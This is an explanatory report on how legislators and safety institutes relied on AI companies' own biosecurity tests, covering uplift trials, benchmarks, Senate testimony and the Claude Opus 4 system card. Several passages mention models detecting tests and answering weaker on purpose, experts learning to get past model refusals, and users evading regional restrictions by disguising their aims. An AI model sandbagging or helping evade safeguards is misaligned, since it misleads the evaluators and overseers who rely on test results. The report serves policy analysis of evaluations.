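# Government reliance on AI companies' own biosecurity testing results

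## What are biological capability tests, and who runs them?

Biological capability tests measure how far an artificial intelligence (AI) model could help someone make a biological weapon. The models tested are mostly large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Much of the testing happens inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. When a frontier developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card (or "model card"), which describes the model and summarises its safety tests. Legislators, ministries and government safety institutes have relied on these summaries because few of them had access to the models before release or the staff and laboratories to test them.

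Officials fear that a person with little training might use a model to reproduce a known pathogen, or that a trained biologist might use one to make a pathogen more dangerous. An October 2023 executive order on AI brought the fear about novices into American policy. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues quote the order's concern with "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" who want biological weapons. The incoming administration revoked the order in January 2025, but developers' own policies still focus on the same worry. Pannu and colleagues would have testers look first for anything that could start a pandemic, because a contagious disease can keep spreading long after an attack, while a toxin harms only the people it reaches.

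Those company policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. A threshold usually also describes the person the model would be helping. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected the wording from twelve developers. Amazon writes of "a non-subject matter expert", Anthropic of people with something like an undergraduate science degree, and Microsoft separates a medium-skilled actor from one with a doctorate. Some policies don't describe anyone. These differences matter because a model helps some people more than others. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a lone actor mainly gains information and troubleshooting advice, and still has to do the physical work. A state programme gains less relative to what it already knows, though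 even a modest gain there could matter more in absolute terms. Officials can therefore learn rather little from a test on undergraduates about how much a model would help a team of experts.

### Uplift

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the internet or other ordinary resources alone. Suppose 200 volunteers attempt a laboratory task. Half of them, the control group, can use the internet, and the other half can also use an AI model. Twenty controls (20%) and 40 AI users (40%) succeed. The uplift is a ratio of 2 (40 ÷ 20), or a difference of 20 percentage points (40 − 20).

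Both numbers are correct, but they can leave different impressions. If success rises from 1% to 2%, the ratio is still 2, but only one more person in a hundred succeeds. If 60% of the controls succeed unaided, the ratio cannot exceed 1.67, even if everyone using the model succeeds. An official therefore learns very little from "twofold uplift" without the control group's score.

Group size matters as much. Suppose 20% of participants succeed without AI and 40% succeed with it. With a hundred people in each group, AI's true effect could be anywhere from multiplying the success rate by about 1.3 to multiplying it by 3.2, by the usual 95% standard. With ten in each group, it could be anything from halving the success rate to raising it more than eightfold. Small studies of this kind often report "no significant uplift", which means only that chance could explain the gap.

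Organisations define "uplift" differently, so two documents that report it can be referring to different measurements. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares how organisations use the term. The research institute RAND counts any improvement in human performance, while the UK's government testers tie the term to harmful real-world tasks. OpenAI has used it for the gain of one model over an earlier model, with no human participants in the comparison.

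### Four kinds of test

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, which testers use to score and compare models. One well-known example, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions about problems in virology laboratories. Benchmarks are cheaper than other tests, though estimates of their development cost vary. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* puts it at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another leading biology benchmark. Running a finished benchmark on another model costs a fraction of what it took to develop and takes little time.

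A benchmark measures a model's answers to questions that experts wrote in expert language. It doesn't measure how much the model would help a novice, who may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. SecureBio explains that scores usually understate a model's ability, because a determined user with good tools can get more out of it than a standard test run does, and because a model may detect a test and give weaker answers than it could. Scores can also be too high if the answers leaked into the training data. Developers try to test an unrestricted version of the model, without its refusals or filters, because a refusal could otherwise be mistaken for a lack of knowledge.

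Benchmarks used to be most useful for ruling out danger, since a model that failed basic questions was unlikely to be much help in a laboratory. They can mostly no longer be used this way, because METR notes that models now outscore experts on most of the biology benchmarks. A high score alone isn't enough to tell how much a real person would gain from using the model.

In expert red-teaming, specialists probe a model for dangerous outputs or for ways past its safeguards. Unlike with a fixed question set, they can follow a promising line over many turns and judge whether a plan would work. Their time accounts for much of the expense. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, outside evaluators should get at least 20 business days for most kinds of test, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

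The weakness of red-teaming is that it seldom has a control group. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), exercises tend to stop once harmful content appears, and reports rarely compare the result with what a motivated person could have found through web search. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 exercise that did make this comparison. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Of its 15 red teams, some had a chatbot and the web and others had only the web, and the exercise found no significant difference between the two groups. Red-team findings also depend heavily on which experts took part, which outsiders can rarely check.

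In an uplift trial, experimenters randomly assign people to work with or without an AI model, then compare their performance. Many trials take place only on paper or on screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked through written questions over two months, and 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds did longer computing tasks. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

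Such a result is less alarming than it sounds, because it comes from answering questions, and nobody had to make anything work. It is also hard to keep the control group from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting these tests, points out that search engines now include AI-written material and that control participants can consult a chatbot after hours. Either would make the measured uplift smaller than the true uplift. Participants' pay and motivation also matter, since bored volunteers don't try as hard as determined attackers would.

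In a wet-lab study, people handle real biological materials in a laboratory. These studies need not involve novices. For example, OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports on improvements that a model proposed to a standard laboratory procedure. An uplift trial in a laboratory is more informative for biosecurity because it involves tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that is hard to write down and usually learned by doing. Until recently, such trials had ten participants or fewer.

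Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the largest such test so far in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete five tasks that together stand in for producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with the safety filters switched off. The assessors did not know who was in which group.

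The planners had expected about 19% of controls and 40% of AI users to complete the core sequence of three tasks. Only 5 of the 76 controls (6.6%) and 4 of the 77 AI users (5.2%) did. The AI users' success rate was 0.79 times that of the controls, with a plausible range of 0.24 to 2.62. With so few successes, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. On cell culture, an easier task, 55.3% of controls and 68.8% of AI users succeeded, a ratio of 1.25 and a difference of 13.5 points that just missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, their best estimate was a 1.4-fold benefit, with a range that still included no benefit. A fair reading is that mid-2025 models gave no large uplift, though a smaller one remains possible.

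Laboratory trials are slow. METR reports that this one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that four new frontier models came out while it ran. Developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, which is too short for a trial of this size. METR proposes running one about every six months and using the results to check the faster tests.

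The results also become outdated. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. In one task, only 29 of the 77 AI users reached the hands-on stage with a workable plan, and those without one had often been badly advised by the model. Of the 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. They may well have been the abler participants, so 41% is a generous estimate of what novices can do with good advice. Still, the 2026 models that Rodriguez and colleagues tried no longer made several of the mistakes, which suggests that a repeat of the trial could find more uplift. The review also weakens the reassuring view that a lack of hands-on skill explains the trial's result. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that inexperience in the laboratory was never much of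 a safeguard.

Even a good laboratory trial leaves out a lot. Active Site's participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project. No one yet has an established way to measure what a model adds to a team of experts. METR expects trials with experts to be much harder to run, since experts are difficult to recruit and success in novel research is difficult to define.

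### The testers

Frontier developers test their own models, usually with in-house safety teams. They also hire contractors to write questions or run experiments where they lack the expertise. Third-party evaluators are neither developers nor governments, although a developer may pay them or give them access to its models. Examples include RAND and SecureBio, which builds biology benchmarks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that a handful of well-resourced organisations hold most of the capacity for rigorous outside testing.

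Three public bodies matter most here. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The European Union's AI Office, which dates from 2024, supervises general-purpose models and enforces the EU's AI Act. In pre-deployment testing, an outside body, public or private, examines a model before its public release.

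All of these outsiders face an information asymmetry: the developer knows much more about the model than the people who must judge it. Some of the secrecy is commercial. Some has a better excuse, because the details of a biological test can be an information hazard, meaning information whose publication could itself help someone do harm. A realistic test may have to stay private for exactly that reason, and an official must then decide how far to trust whoever ran it. Four degrees of independence are worth keeping apart:

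1. The company's bare statement. The developer says that a model is safe, or that it has crossed a threshold, and gives no results that anyone could examine.
2. Tests the company ran and summarised. A typical system card consists largely of these. The developer chooses the tests and the participants, and decides what to publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this companies "grading their own homework".
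3. Outside tests the company commissioned or enabled. An outsider does the work, but the developer supplies the model and sometimes the money. Brundage and colleagues warn that developers can also influence the timing, the scope and what gets published.
4. Tests a government designed and ran itself. UK AISI, for example, has written its own biology and chemistry questions and scored the models against people with doctorates or similar experience.

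These categories overlap somewhat. Active Site's trial counts as an outside test that companies enabled because one of its two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include frontier developers. The funders advised on the trial's design but had no authority over it. A government that writes every test question itself may still need the developer to provide an unrestricted version of the model before release.

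Independence also doesn't guarantee quality. A government's multiple-choice test may be a worse measure of what a novice can do at a laboratory bench than a well-run, industry-funded trial.

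## How did company results enter law-making and official assessments?

Between 2023 and 2026, officials encountered the companies' biology findings in Senate testimony, expert reports and an open letter, and in connection with a briefing to the UN Security Council. They relied on those findings most when they wanted to know what the newest general-purpose models could do. On other questions, such as whether to screen orders for synthetic DNA, officials had older evidence that did not come from AI companies. The companies often supplied a summary or a forecast without the scores needed to check it.

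### The Senate hearing of July 2023

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 25 July 2023. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) explains that some steps in making a biological weapon take specialist knowledge that a person can't find on Google or in a textbook. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to find out whether current models could supply that knowledge. Amodei said the models could fill in some of the steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". He extrapolated that, if progress continued, there was a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years, unless developers added safeguards.

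Amodei told the senators that he was describing the findings "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered a private briefing to any who wanted more. Anthropic had already briefed government officials and private research institutes, and he said all of them found the results disquieting. He named one outside source, Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, who had told the Senate about similar concerns that March. Matheny's testimony showed that another well-informed person was worried, but it did not verify Anthropic's results.

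The day after the hearing, Anthropic published a blog post about the study, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). According to the post, the work with experts took more than 150 hours. The experts used a private interface without the monitoring that applied to the public product, and they learned how to get past the model's refusals. They got accurate, detailed answers at an expert level infrequently in most of the areas they studied, but frequently in others. Anthropic judged that the help to an attacker was "likely small today, but growing relatively fast".

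The post contains no scores, although Anthropic had developed quantitative tests. Anthropic also did not give the number of experts, name the areas where the model did well, or explain how the answers were graded. It called the details highly sensitive, which is a fair reason for withholding some of them but seems a weaker reason for withholding the number of experts.

A more serious gap was the lack of a published control group. Anthropic thought that a model without safeguards could help an attacker more than the internet alone, but it listed the comparison with a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run. Senators therefore heard a warning about uplift based on red-teaming results that did not include a reported measurement of it.

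Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, focused on the forecast, which was the least certain part of the testimony. In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he said before any witness had spoken that several of them had "put the timeline at 2 years" for the most severe biological dangers, and that it might be shorter. Amodei had written two to three years, and only if safeguards were missing. Blumenthal later conflated the biological warning with "superhuman AI", which he understood all three witnesses to expect within perhaps a couple of years. Amodei distinguished the two and said fully autonomous AI was further off. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who was also testifying, said such AI could take a few years or a couple of decades.

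None of the four senators in the first round of questions asked how Anthropic had done its study. Blumenthal asked about elections, Josh Hawley about Google's stake in Anthropic, Amy Klobuchar about deepfakes and scams, and Marsha Blackburn about privacy and musicians' incomes. Even so, Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) presented biology as the main concern of the day and did not indicate how little of the questioning dealt with the evidence.

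Amodei and Blumenthal both used Anthropic's unpublished result to argue that the country needed something better than company results. Amodei recommended compulsory safety tests before release, including tests by third parties and by the government's own national security experts. He also wanted Congress to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, because the science of testing was at an early stage. If nobody could measure the risks, he warned, regulation would "all be a rubber stamp". Blumenthal preferred a new public agency to do the testing.

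The two-to-three-year forecast covered the period from mid-2025 to mid-2026. Anthropic's evidence from shortly before then was mixed. Its *Strategic warning for AI risk* describes a small controlled study in which novices with a model did somewhat better than novices without one, but even the best plan had mistakes that would have made it fail. Anthropic still activated stronger safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution. Active Site's laboratory trial, which used models from the same period, then found no large uplift. On this evidence, the forecast had not come true by mid-2025. It is much harder to judge whether it had by mid-2026, because the models of 2026 are considerably better than those in the trial.

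### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

Sharing test results was voluntary until President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 made it mandatory. According to a summary by the legislation-tracking site LegisTrack, the Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for very capable models that could pose serious security risks. Developers had to report on training, on who owned the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and on the results of red-team tests. The order drew its legal authority from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

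The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) singled out biology in its reporting requirements. Until NIST wrote the red-teaming guidance the order called for, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. A company could therefore report the results of a poor test, or have no results to report if it had not run one. The government would see more of the companies' evidence, but the companies would still choose how to produce it.

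The duty initially covered only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, at about a fifth of the general threshold. The reports went to the government, so outside scientists could not use them to check what a company had told the public.

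The White House had begun to act on AI risks before Amodei testified in July. On 21 July, four days before the hearing, it announced voluntary commitments by seven companies, which included internal and external testing for biosecurity and cybersecurity risks. At the hearing, Blumenthal called those commitments "unspecific and unenforceable". The October order can be read as an attempt to fix that, even without Anthropic's study. The study may still have influenced the order, since Anthropic had briefed officials by then and the order reflected the same worry about inexperienced attackers.

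The reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and a replacement order told officials to review everything the government had done under it and identify any action that might be an obstacle to the new administration's policy (reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). A further order in June 2026 brought back some government testing, but of cyber capabilities. CPO Magazine's *New US National Security Order Calls for Pre-Release Access* describes a benchmarking process and a request for up to 30 days of early access, with no mandatory tests. Neither of Trump's orders replaced the duty to report biology results, although state and EU laws have since introduced disclosure rules.

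### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

While the reporting duty was taking effect, OpenAI published a study that gave officials much more information than Anthropic's had. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an uplift trial with 100 participants. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4.

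Each participant did five written research tasks, one for each stage of a hypothetical attack, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks and the marking scheme. Its experts marked the answers out of ten for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing who had used the model. OpenAI recorded how long participants took and how difficult they found the work.

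| Average gain with GPT-4, out of 10 | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Students | 0.25 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and said the result was not conclusive. The company acknowledged that the trial, with about 25 people in each arm, could detect only very large effects. The gain in completeness may also be overstated, because language models write long answers and people with a search engine don't always note down everything they find.

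OpenAI gave the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had a version that could refuse. Those refusals could explain some of the greater benefit to experts that the table seems to show, so the trial can't show who would gain more from an unrestricted model. The students, whose median age was 25, were also more experienced than OpenAI had intended, which makes them a poor stand-in for novices.

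RAND had released the results of its own experiment about a week earlier and concluded that models of that generation did not increase access to the relevant information. OpenAI was slightly more worried by its own results, and suggested that its larger sample, its research version of GPT-4 and its use of individuals instead of teams might explain the difference. Some readers missed this difference, and one online commentary on the study was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, though the trial was too small to rule out an effect.

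This was about the best evidence available to an official in early 2024. A company and an independent institute had both used control groups, and neither had found that AI gave a large advantage on written tasks. OpenAI withheld the tasks and the marking scheme as information hazards, but it published the design, the scores and its main doubts. Outsiders could therefore usefully dispute its interpretation, which they could not do with Anthropic's 2023 summary.

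### The International AI Safety Reports

Governments also commissioned an assessment that no single company or country would control. After a November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, thirty countries nominated advisers to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. Its writers review existing research and don't test models themselves, so they can depend on the companies for facts even when their judgement is independent.

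The January 2025 International AI Safety Report marks work from AI companies with an asterisk in its reference list, which makes its reliance on company results unusually easy to see. The newest biology finding in its summary was that a general-purpose model had sometimes written better plans for producing biological weapons than experts with internet access. The summary added that one company had raised its own risk rating from "low" to "medium" in response. Both points came from OpenAI's testing of its o1 model. The report's independent experts weighed the company's result and warned that a real attempt would still need substantial resources and expertise, but they had not reproduced the result.

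The 2026 edition gave similar prominence to company decisions. It reported that several developers had released models with extra safeguards in 2025, after failing to rule out that the models could help novices make such weapons. The decisions are public, so a reviewer can report them without having to trust the developers, but the reasons for them came mostly from tests that the developers had run or commissioned.

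The writers could also draw on evidence from outside the companies, including RAND's experiment and, by the second edition, the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed with academic and non-profit partners. For specialised biological design tools, which many universities build and release openly, they had research literature to which frontier developers had contributed little. The companies' share of the evidence was greatest for the newest chatbots, especially models that outsiders could not examine before release.

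### Rules that needed little from the companies

Some official work bypassed the companies altogether. The executive order that created the reporting duty also required the Defense Department to commission a study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government on science. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) drew mainly on scientific literature about specialised design tools. Its committee concluded that no available tool could design a new virus from scratch. The report provided substantial evidence from outside the industry, but it left most of officials' questions about chatbots unanswered.

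Another federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), urged the government to help independent researchers get access to certain models whose weights developers keep private, in addition to the access that the US AI Safety Institute had. It also called for testing some models before their developers made the weights widely available, and for publishing the results where possible. These recommendations suggest that NTIA staff did not regard system cards as enough.

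The screening of synthetic DNA is the clearest example of a biosecurity policy that AI companies' test results did not drive. Laboratories can order custom DNA online. Sellers that screen orders check the requested sequence against known dangerous ones and verify that the customer is legitimate. Synthesis companies formed a consortium to do this voluntarily in 2009, long before chatbots became a biosecurity concern. Executive Order 14110 led to a federal screening framework in 2024, and in May 2025 Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace it within 90 days.

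In February 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would make screening compulsory. The AI companies publicly backed it in June. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, reports that two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, organised an open letter to Congress. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, along with biologists, former security officials and several DNA manufacturers.

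The letter, which appears in full in the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), contains no company test results. Its one specific claim about performance is that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in their own fields, which matches the results of the Virology Capabilities Test, an outside benchmark. The signatories called the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed". They also wrote that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI", and they were right, because a law against selling dangerous DNA to strangers would be sensible even if language models had never existed.

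The companies' main contribution in June 2026 was their authority. Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the letter was a chance to show lawmakers that the AI and DNA industries shared a concern. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, an advisory body that Congress created, shared the letter in its newsletter, noting its 69 signatories and singling out the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind (NSCEB, 2026). The AI companies were asking for rules on another industry's product, but DNA manufacturers, who would have to do the screening, had signed too.

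Senator Jon Ossoff, who had attended the 2023 hearing, used the letter within three weeks. On 24 June, more than 400 days after Trump's order, he wrote to the White House science office to ask what had become of the screening framework. The Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) quotes the signatories' warning of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons will erode, but omits their preceding sentence about mixed evidence. The official document in 2023 also included the warning without its qualification.

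Besides the quotation, Ossoff cited two studies published in scientific journals. In the first, from 2022, researchers retrained a drug-discovery model to propose toxic molecules. The second, from 2025, examined tools that redesign proteins so that they resemble known dangerous ones. Microsoft researchers led the second study, so it was not independent of the technology industry, but its methods were peer reviewed. Neither study tested a chatbot with human users. For his argument about chatbot users, Ossoff had only the signatories' forecast, although his request to the science office did not depend on it.

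### The September 2026 misuse report

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic gave officials a different sort of evidence. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes what some of the company's customers actually tried to do between December 2025 and August 2026, and covers seven kinds of misuse, from cyberattacks to fraud. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the report includes five case studies of researchers who had used Claude for advanced biology with possible military uses. Anthropic banned their accounts.

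Outsiders could check very little of this. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company did not name the researchers, their institutions or their countries, partly because it was unsure what they intended. It said they had got around its regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. In one case, a scientist wanted help with a grant application for research on a mosquito-borne virus. Hiding the purpose of an experiment is suspicious, but a scientist in a blocked country might hide information just to keep using the product.

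Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* explains that defensive biology, such as work on a new vaccine, can resemble work on a weapon, and reports that Anthropic said it had erred on the side of caution. That caution is reasonable for a company deciding whether to close an account, since a mistaken ban does limited harm, but it makes the cases weaker evidence of weapons programmes. Engadget's headline is also much firmer than Anthropic's wording. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) quotes the company as describing use "in ways that could support biological weapons development".

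Nobody can estimate from these five cases how common such misuse is, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel activity it had found and wrote that the cases were not typical. It also did not publish how many accounts it had reviewed, so readers cannot calculate a rate to compare with a later year or another company. The users had worked with the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not with Anthropic's most capable ones. Anthropic shared intelligence with authorities where it considered this appropriate, so some governments may know much more than the public does, but they would still have started from what Anthropic noticed and decided to pass on.

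Thirteen days later the subject reached the UN Security Council. France had convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, and Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that executives from three leading AI companies briefed the members. Amodei spoke by video and, according to *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), proposed that countries start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He saw two main risks. He gave bioterrorism as an example of one, and the other was that models could advance beyond their developers' control.

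The misuse report made the proposal timely, but the case for a ban doesn't depend on whether those five researchers were working on weapons. Amodei told the Council that Anthropic tests every model for dangerous capabilities in areas such as biology and publishes its risk reports. Diplomats could not judge from this statement how good the tests were. To find out, they would have to read Anthropic's own reports or ask one of the few governments that have their own testers.

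Bengio, who had no model to sell, also briefed the Council and called for governments to license frontier AI. *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he too drew on the companies' statements, arguing that AI labs themselves admit catastrophic risks. Such an admission is easier to believe than an assurance of safety, since few companies like to call their own products dangerous. But a developer can also gain from alarm if it makes the models look powerful or leads to rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

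## What do the companies' reports contain, and how strong is the evidence?

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 is a useful example of how a company went from tests to a decision in the kind of report officials relied on. It includes the scores that would have worried the company, which most competitors' reports at the time did not.

### The Claude Opus 4 system card

The card covers Claude Opus 4 and a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 safeguards were for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use biological or other unconventional weapons. ASL-4 safeguards were for models that could substantially help a state programme with moderate resources. Most of the tests were meant to rule a level out. If a model did badly enough, Anthropic could be confident that the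 model did not need that level's safeguards.

The biology section has ten tests. The first seven in the table bear mainly on ASL-3 and the last three on ASL-4.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Trial of people planning to acquire a weapon | Up to 2.8 times the control score is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant risk | 2.53 times |
| Red-teaming by Deloitte staff over three days | None; written judgement | More risk at some stages, but errors that would have stopped many attackers |
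| Two long virology tasks for the model alone | Under 50% rules ASL-3 out; over 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above the line, like an earlier model |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Match or beat experts on 27 | Beat experts on 17 |
| Getting DNA orders past sellers' screening | Full success on at least one of ten targets | No full success |
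| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
| Creative biology questions | No clear line; an earlier model scored 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Six computational biology tasks | Lower and upper bounds for each task | Clearly under the lower bound on four |
| Red-teaming by one expert over two days | None; written judgement | Unlikely to help experts to a substantially concerning degree |

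Some of these results are weaker than they look. The scores on the long virology tasks reflect the best of five attempts. Anthropic considered the 33 weapons questions unreliable because people marked the answers by hand. It also found that models could solve some of the computational tasks by looking up or remembering published results instead of doing the analysis the tasks were meant to test.

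The tests also gave conflicting results. Opus 4 crossed the threshold on the Virology Capabilities Test and on one of the two long tasks, but not on most of the others. Anthropic did not publish a rule for combining the results. It wrote that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world, and that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model, which it did not describe in the card.

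### The acquisition trial and the missing 25 points

The acquisition trial was the only one of the ten tests that compared people who had the model with people who didn't. Such trials were rare. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies, credits only Anthropic with one. OpenAI's 100-participant trial from early 2024 tested a much older model.

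Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Two outside firms supplied the participants, and Deloitte, a consultancy, marked the plans against a detailed rubric.

| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | n/a |
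| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 times |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 times |

Every participant made critical errors, including those who had Opus 4.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, point out that no model could have reached the upper line if 100% was the highest possible mark. The line was five times the control group's score of 25%, or 125%, while a perfect score would have been only four times the control group's.

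Anthropic gave an alternative version of the upper line, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but did not define the term. If raw uplift means the assisted score minus the control score, participants needed an assisted score of 105%, which is also impossible. Ho and Berg suggest that it may mean the gain divided by the assisted score. On that definition, the alternative would be equivalent to the fivefold line, because a fivefold uplift always gives a raw uplift of (5 − 1) ÷ 5 = 0.8.

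Anthropic did not give the range of possible marks, so they may have been able to exceed 100%. More likely, the fivefold threshold came from a different setting. Anthropic wrote that it took the thresholds from its analysis of the threat and applied similar ones to the written trial "to be conservative". In a real attack, an unaided novice's chance of success is presumably far below 25%, so a fivefold increase is quite possible. In the trial, the control group already scored 25%, so a fivefold increase would require a score of 125%, which is impossible if marks stop at 100%. Using the upper threshold in the trial was therefore not conservative, because it was harder to reach there than in a real attack.

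This left the lower line, 2.8 times the control score, as the only effective threshold. In this trial it came to 70%, and the Opus 4 group scored 63%. But the ratio depends heavily on how the control group, which had ten or fewer people, happened to perform. If the control group had scored 20%, the same 63% would have been an uplift of 3.15, which is over the line, and if it had scored 30%, the uplift would have been 2.1. Both control scores are well within the ±13 points that Anthropic reported for the group.

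### From the scores to the decision

On a literal reading, an uplift of 2.53 was acceptable, but Anthropic called it "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". It also considered the red-teamers' concerns and the high scores on the long virology tasks. It concluded that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" and released Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that Anthropic was not certain the model could help a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon, but had not excluded the possibility.

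I would not want a company to have done anything else with such noisy numbers.

The same discretion can also lead to a less cautious decision, as it did with Sonnet 4. That model scored 55% and 63.5% on the long virology tasks, between the two thresholds, where Anthropic's rule called for further evaluation. Anthropic had run the acquisition trial on an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that it thought was probably less capable. It still ruled out ASL-3, and wrote that it planned more testing but did not expect the results to change its decision. Anthropic may well have been right, because the red-teamers had found Sonnet 4 clearly weaker than Opus 4. But an official could not have predicted either decision from the thresholds and scores alone.

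Outsiders did a good deal of the work. Deloitte graded the plans, and SecureBio helped write several tests. Anthropic shared its full assessment, including results it considered too sensitive to publish, with its outside red-teamers and pre-deployment testers. But Anthropic chose the tests, set the thresholds, interpreted the scores and made the decision, and nobody outside the company had to agree.

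According to the card's short passage on nuclear weapons, the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy, tests Claude for nuclear and radiological risks and gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance. Anthropic has to trust this summary because the government holds the secrets in that field. In biology, the company has more information than the government, which has to rely on the company's summary instead.

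### OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the product as "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its own safety policy. A model reaches that level if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this and described the rating as a precaution.

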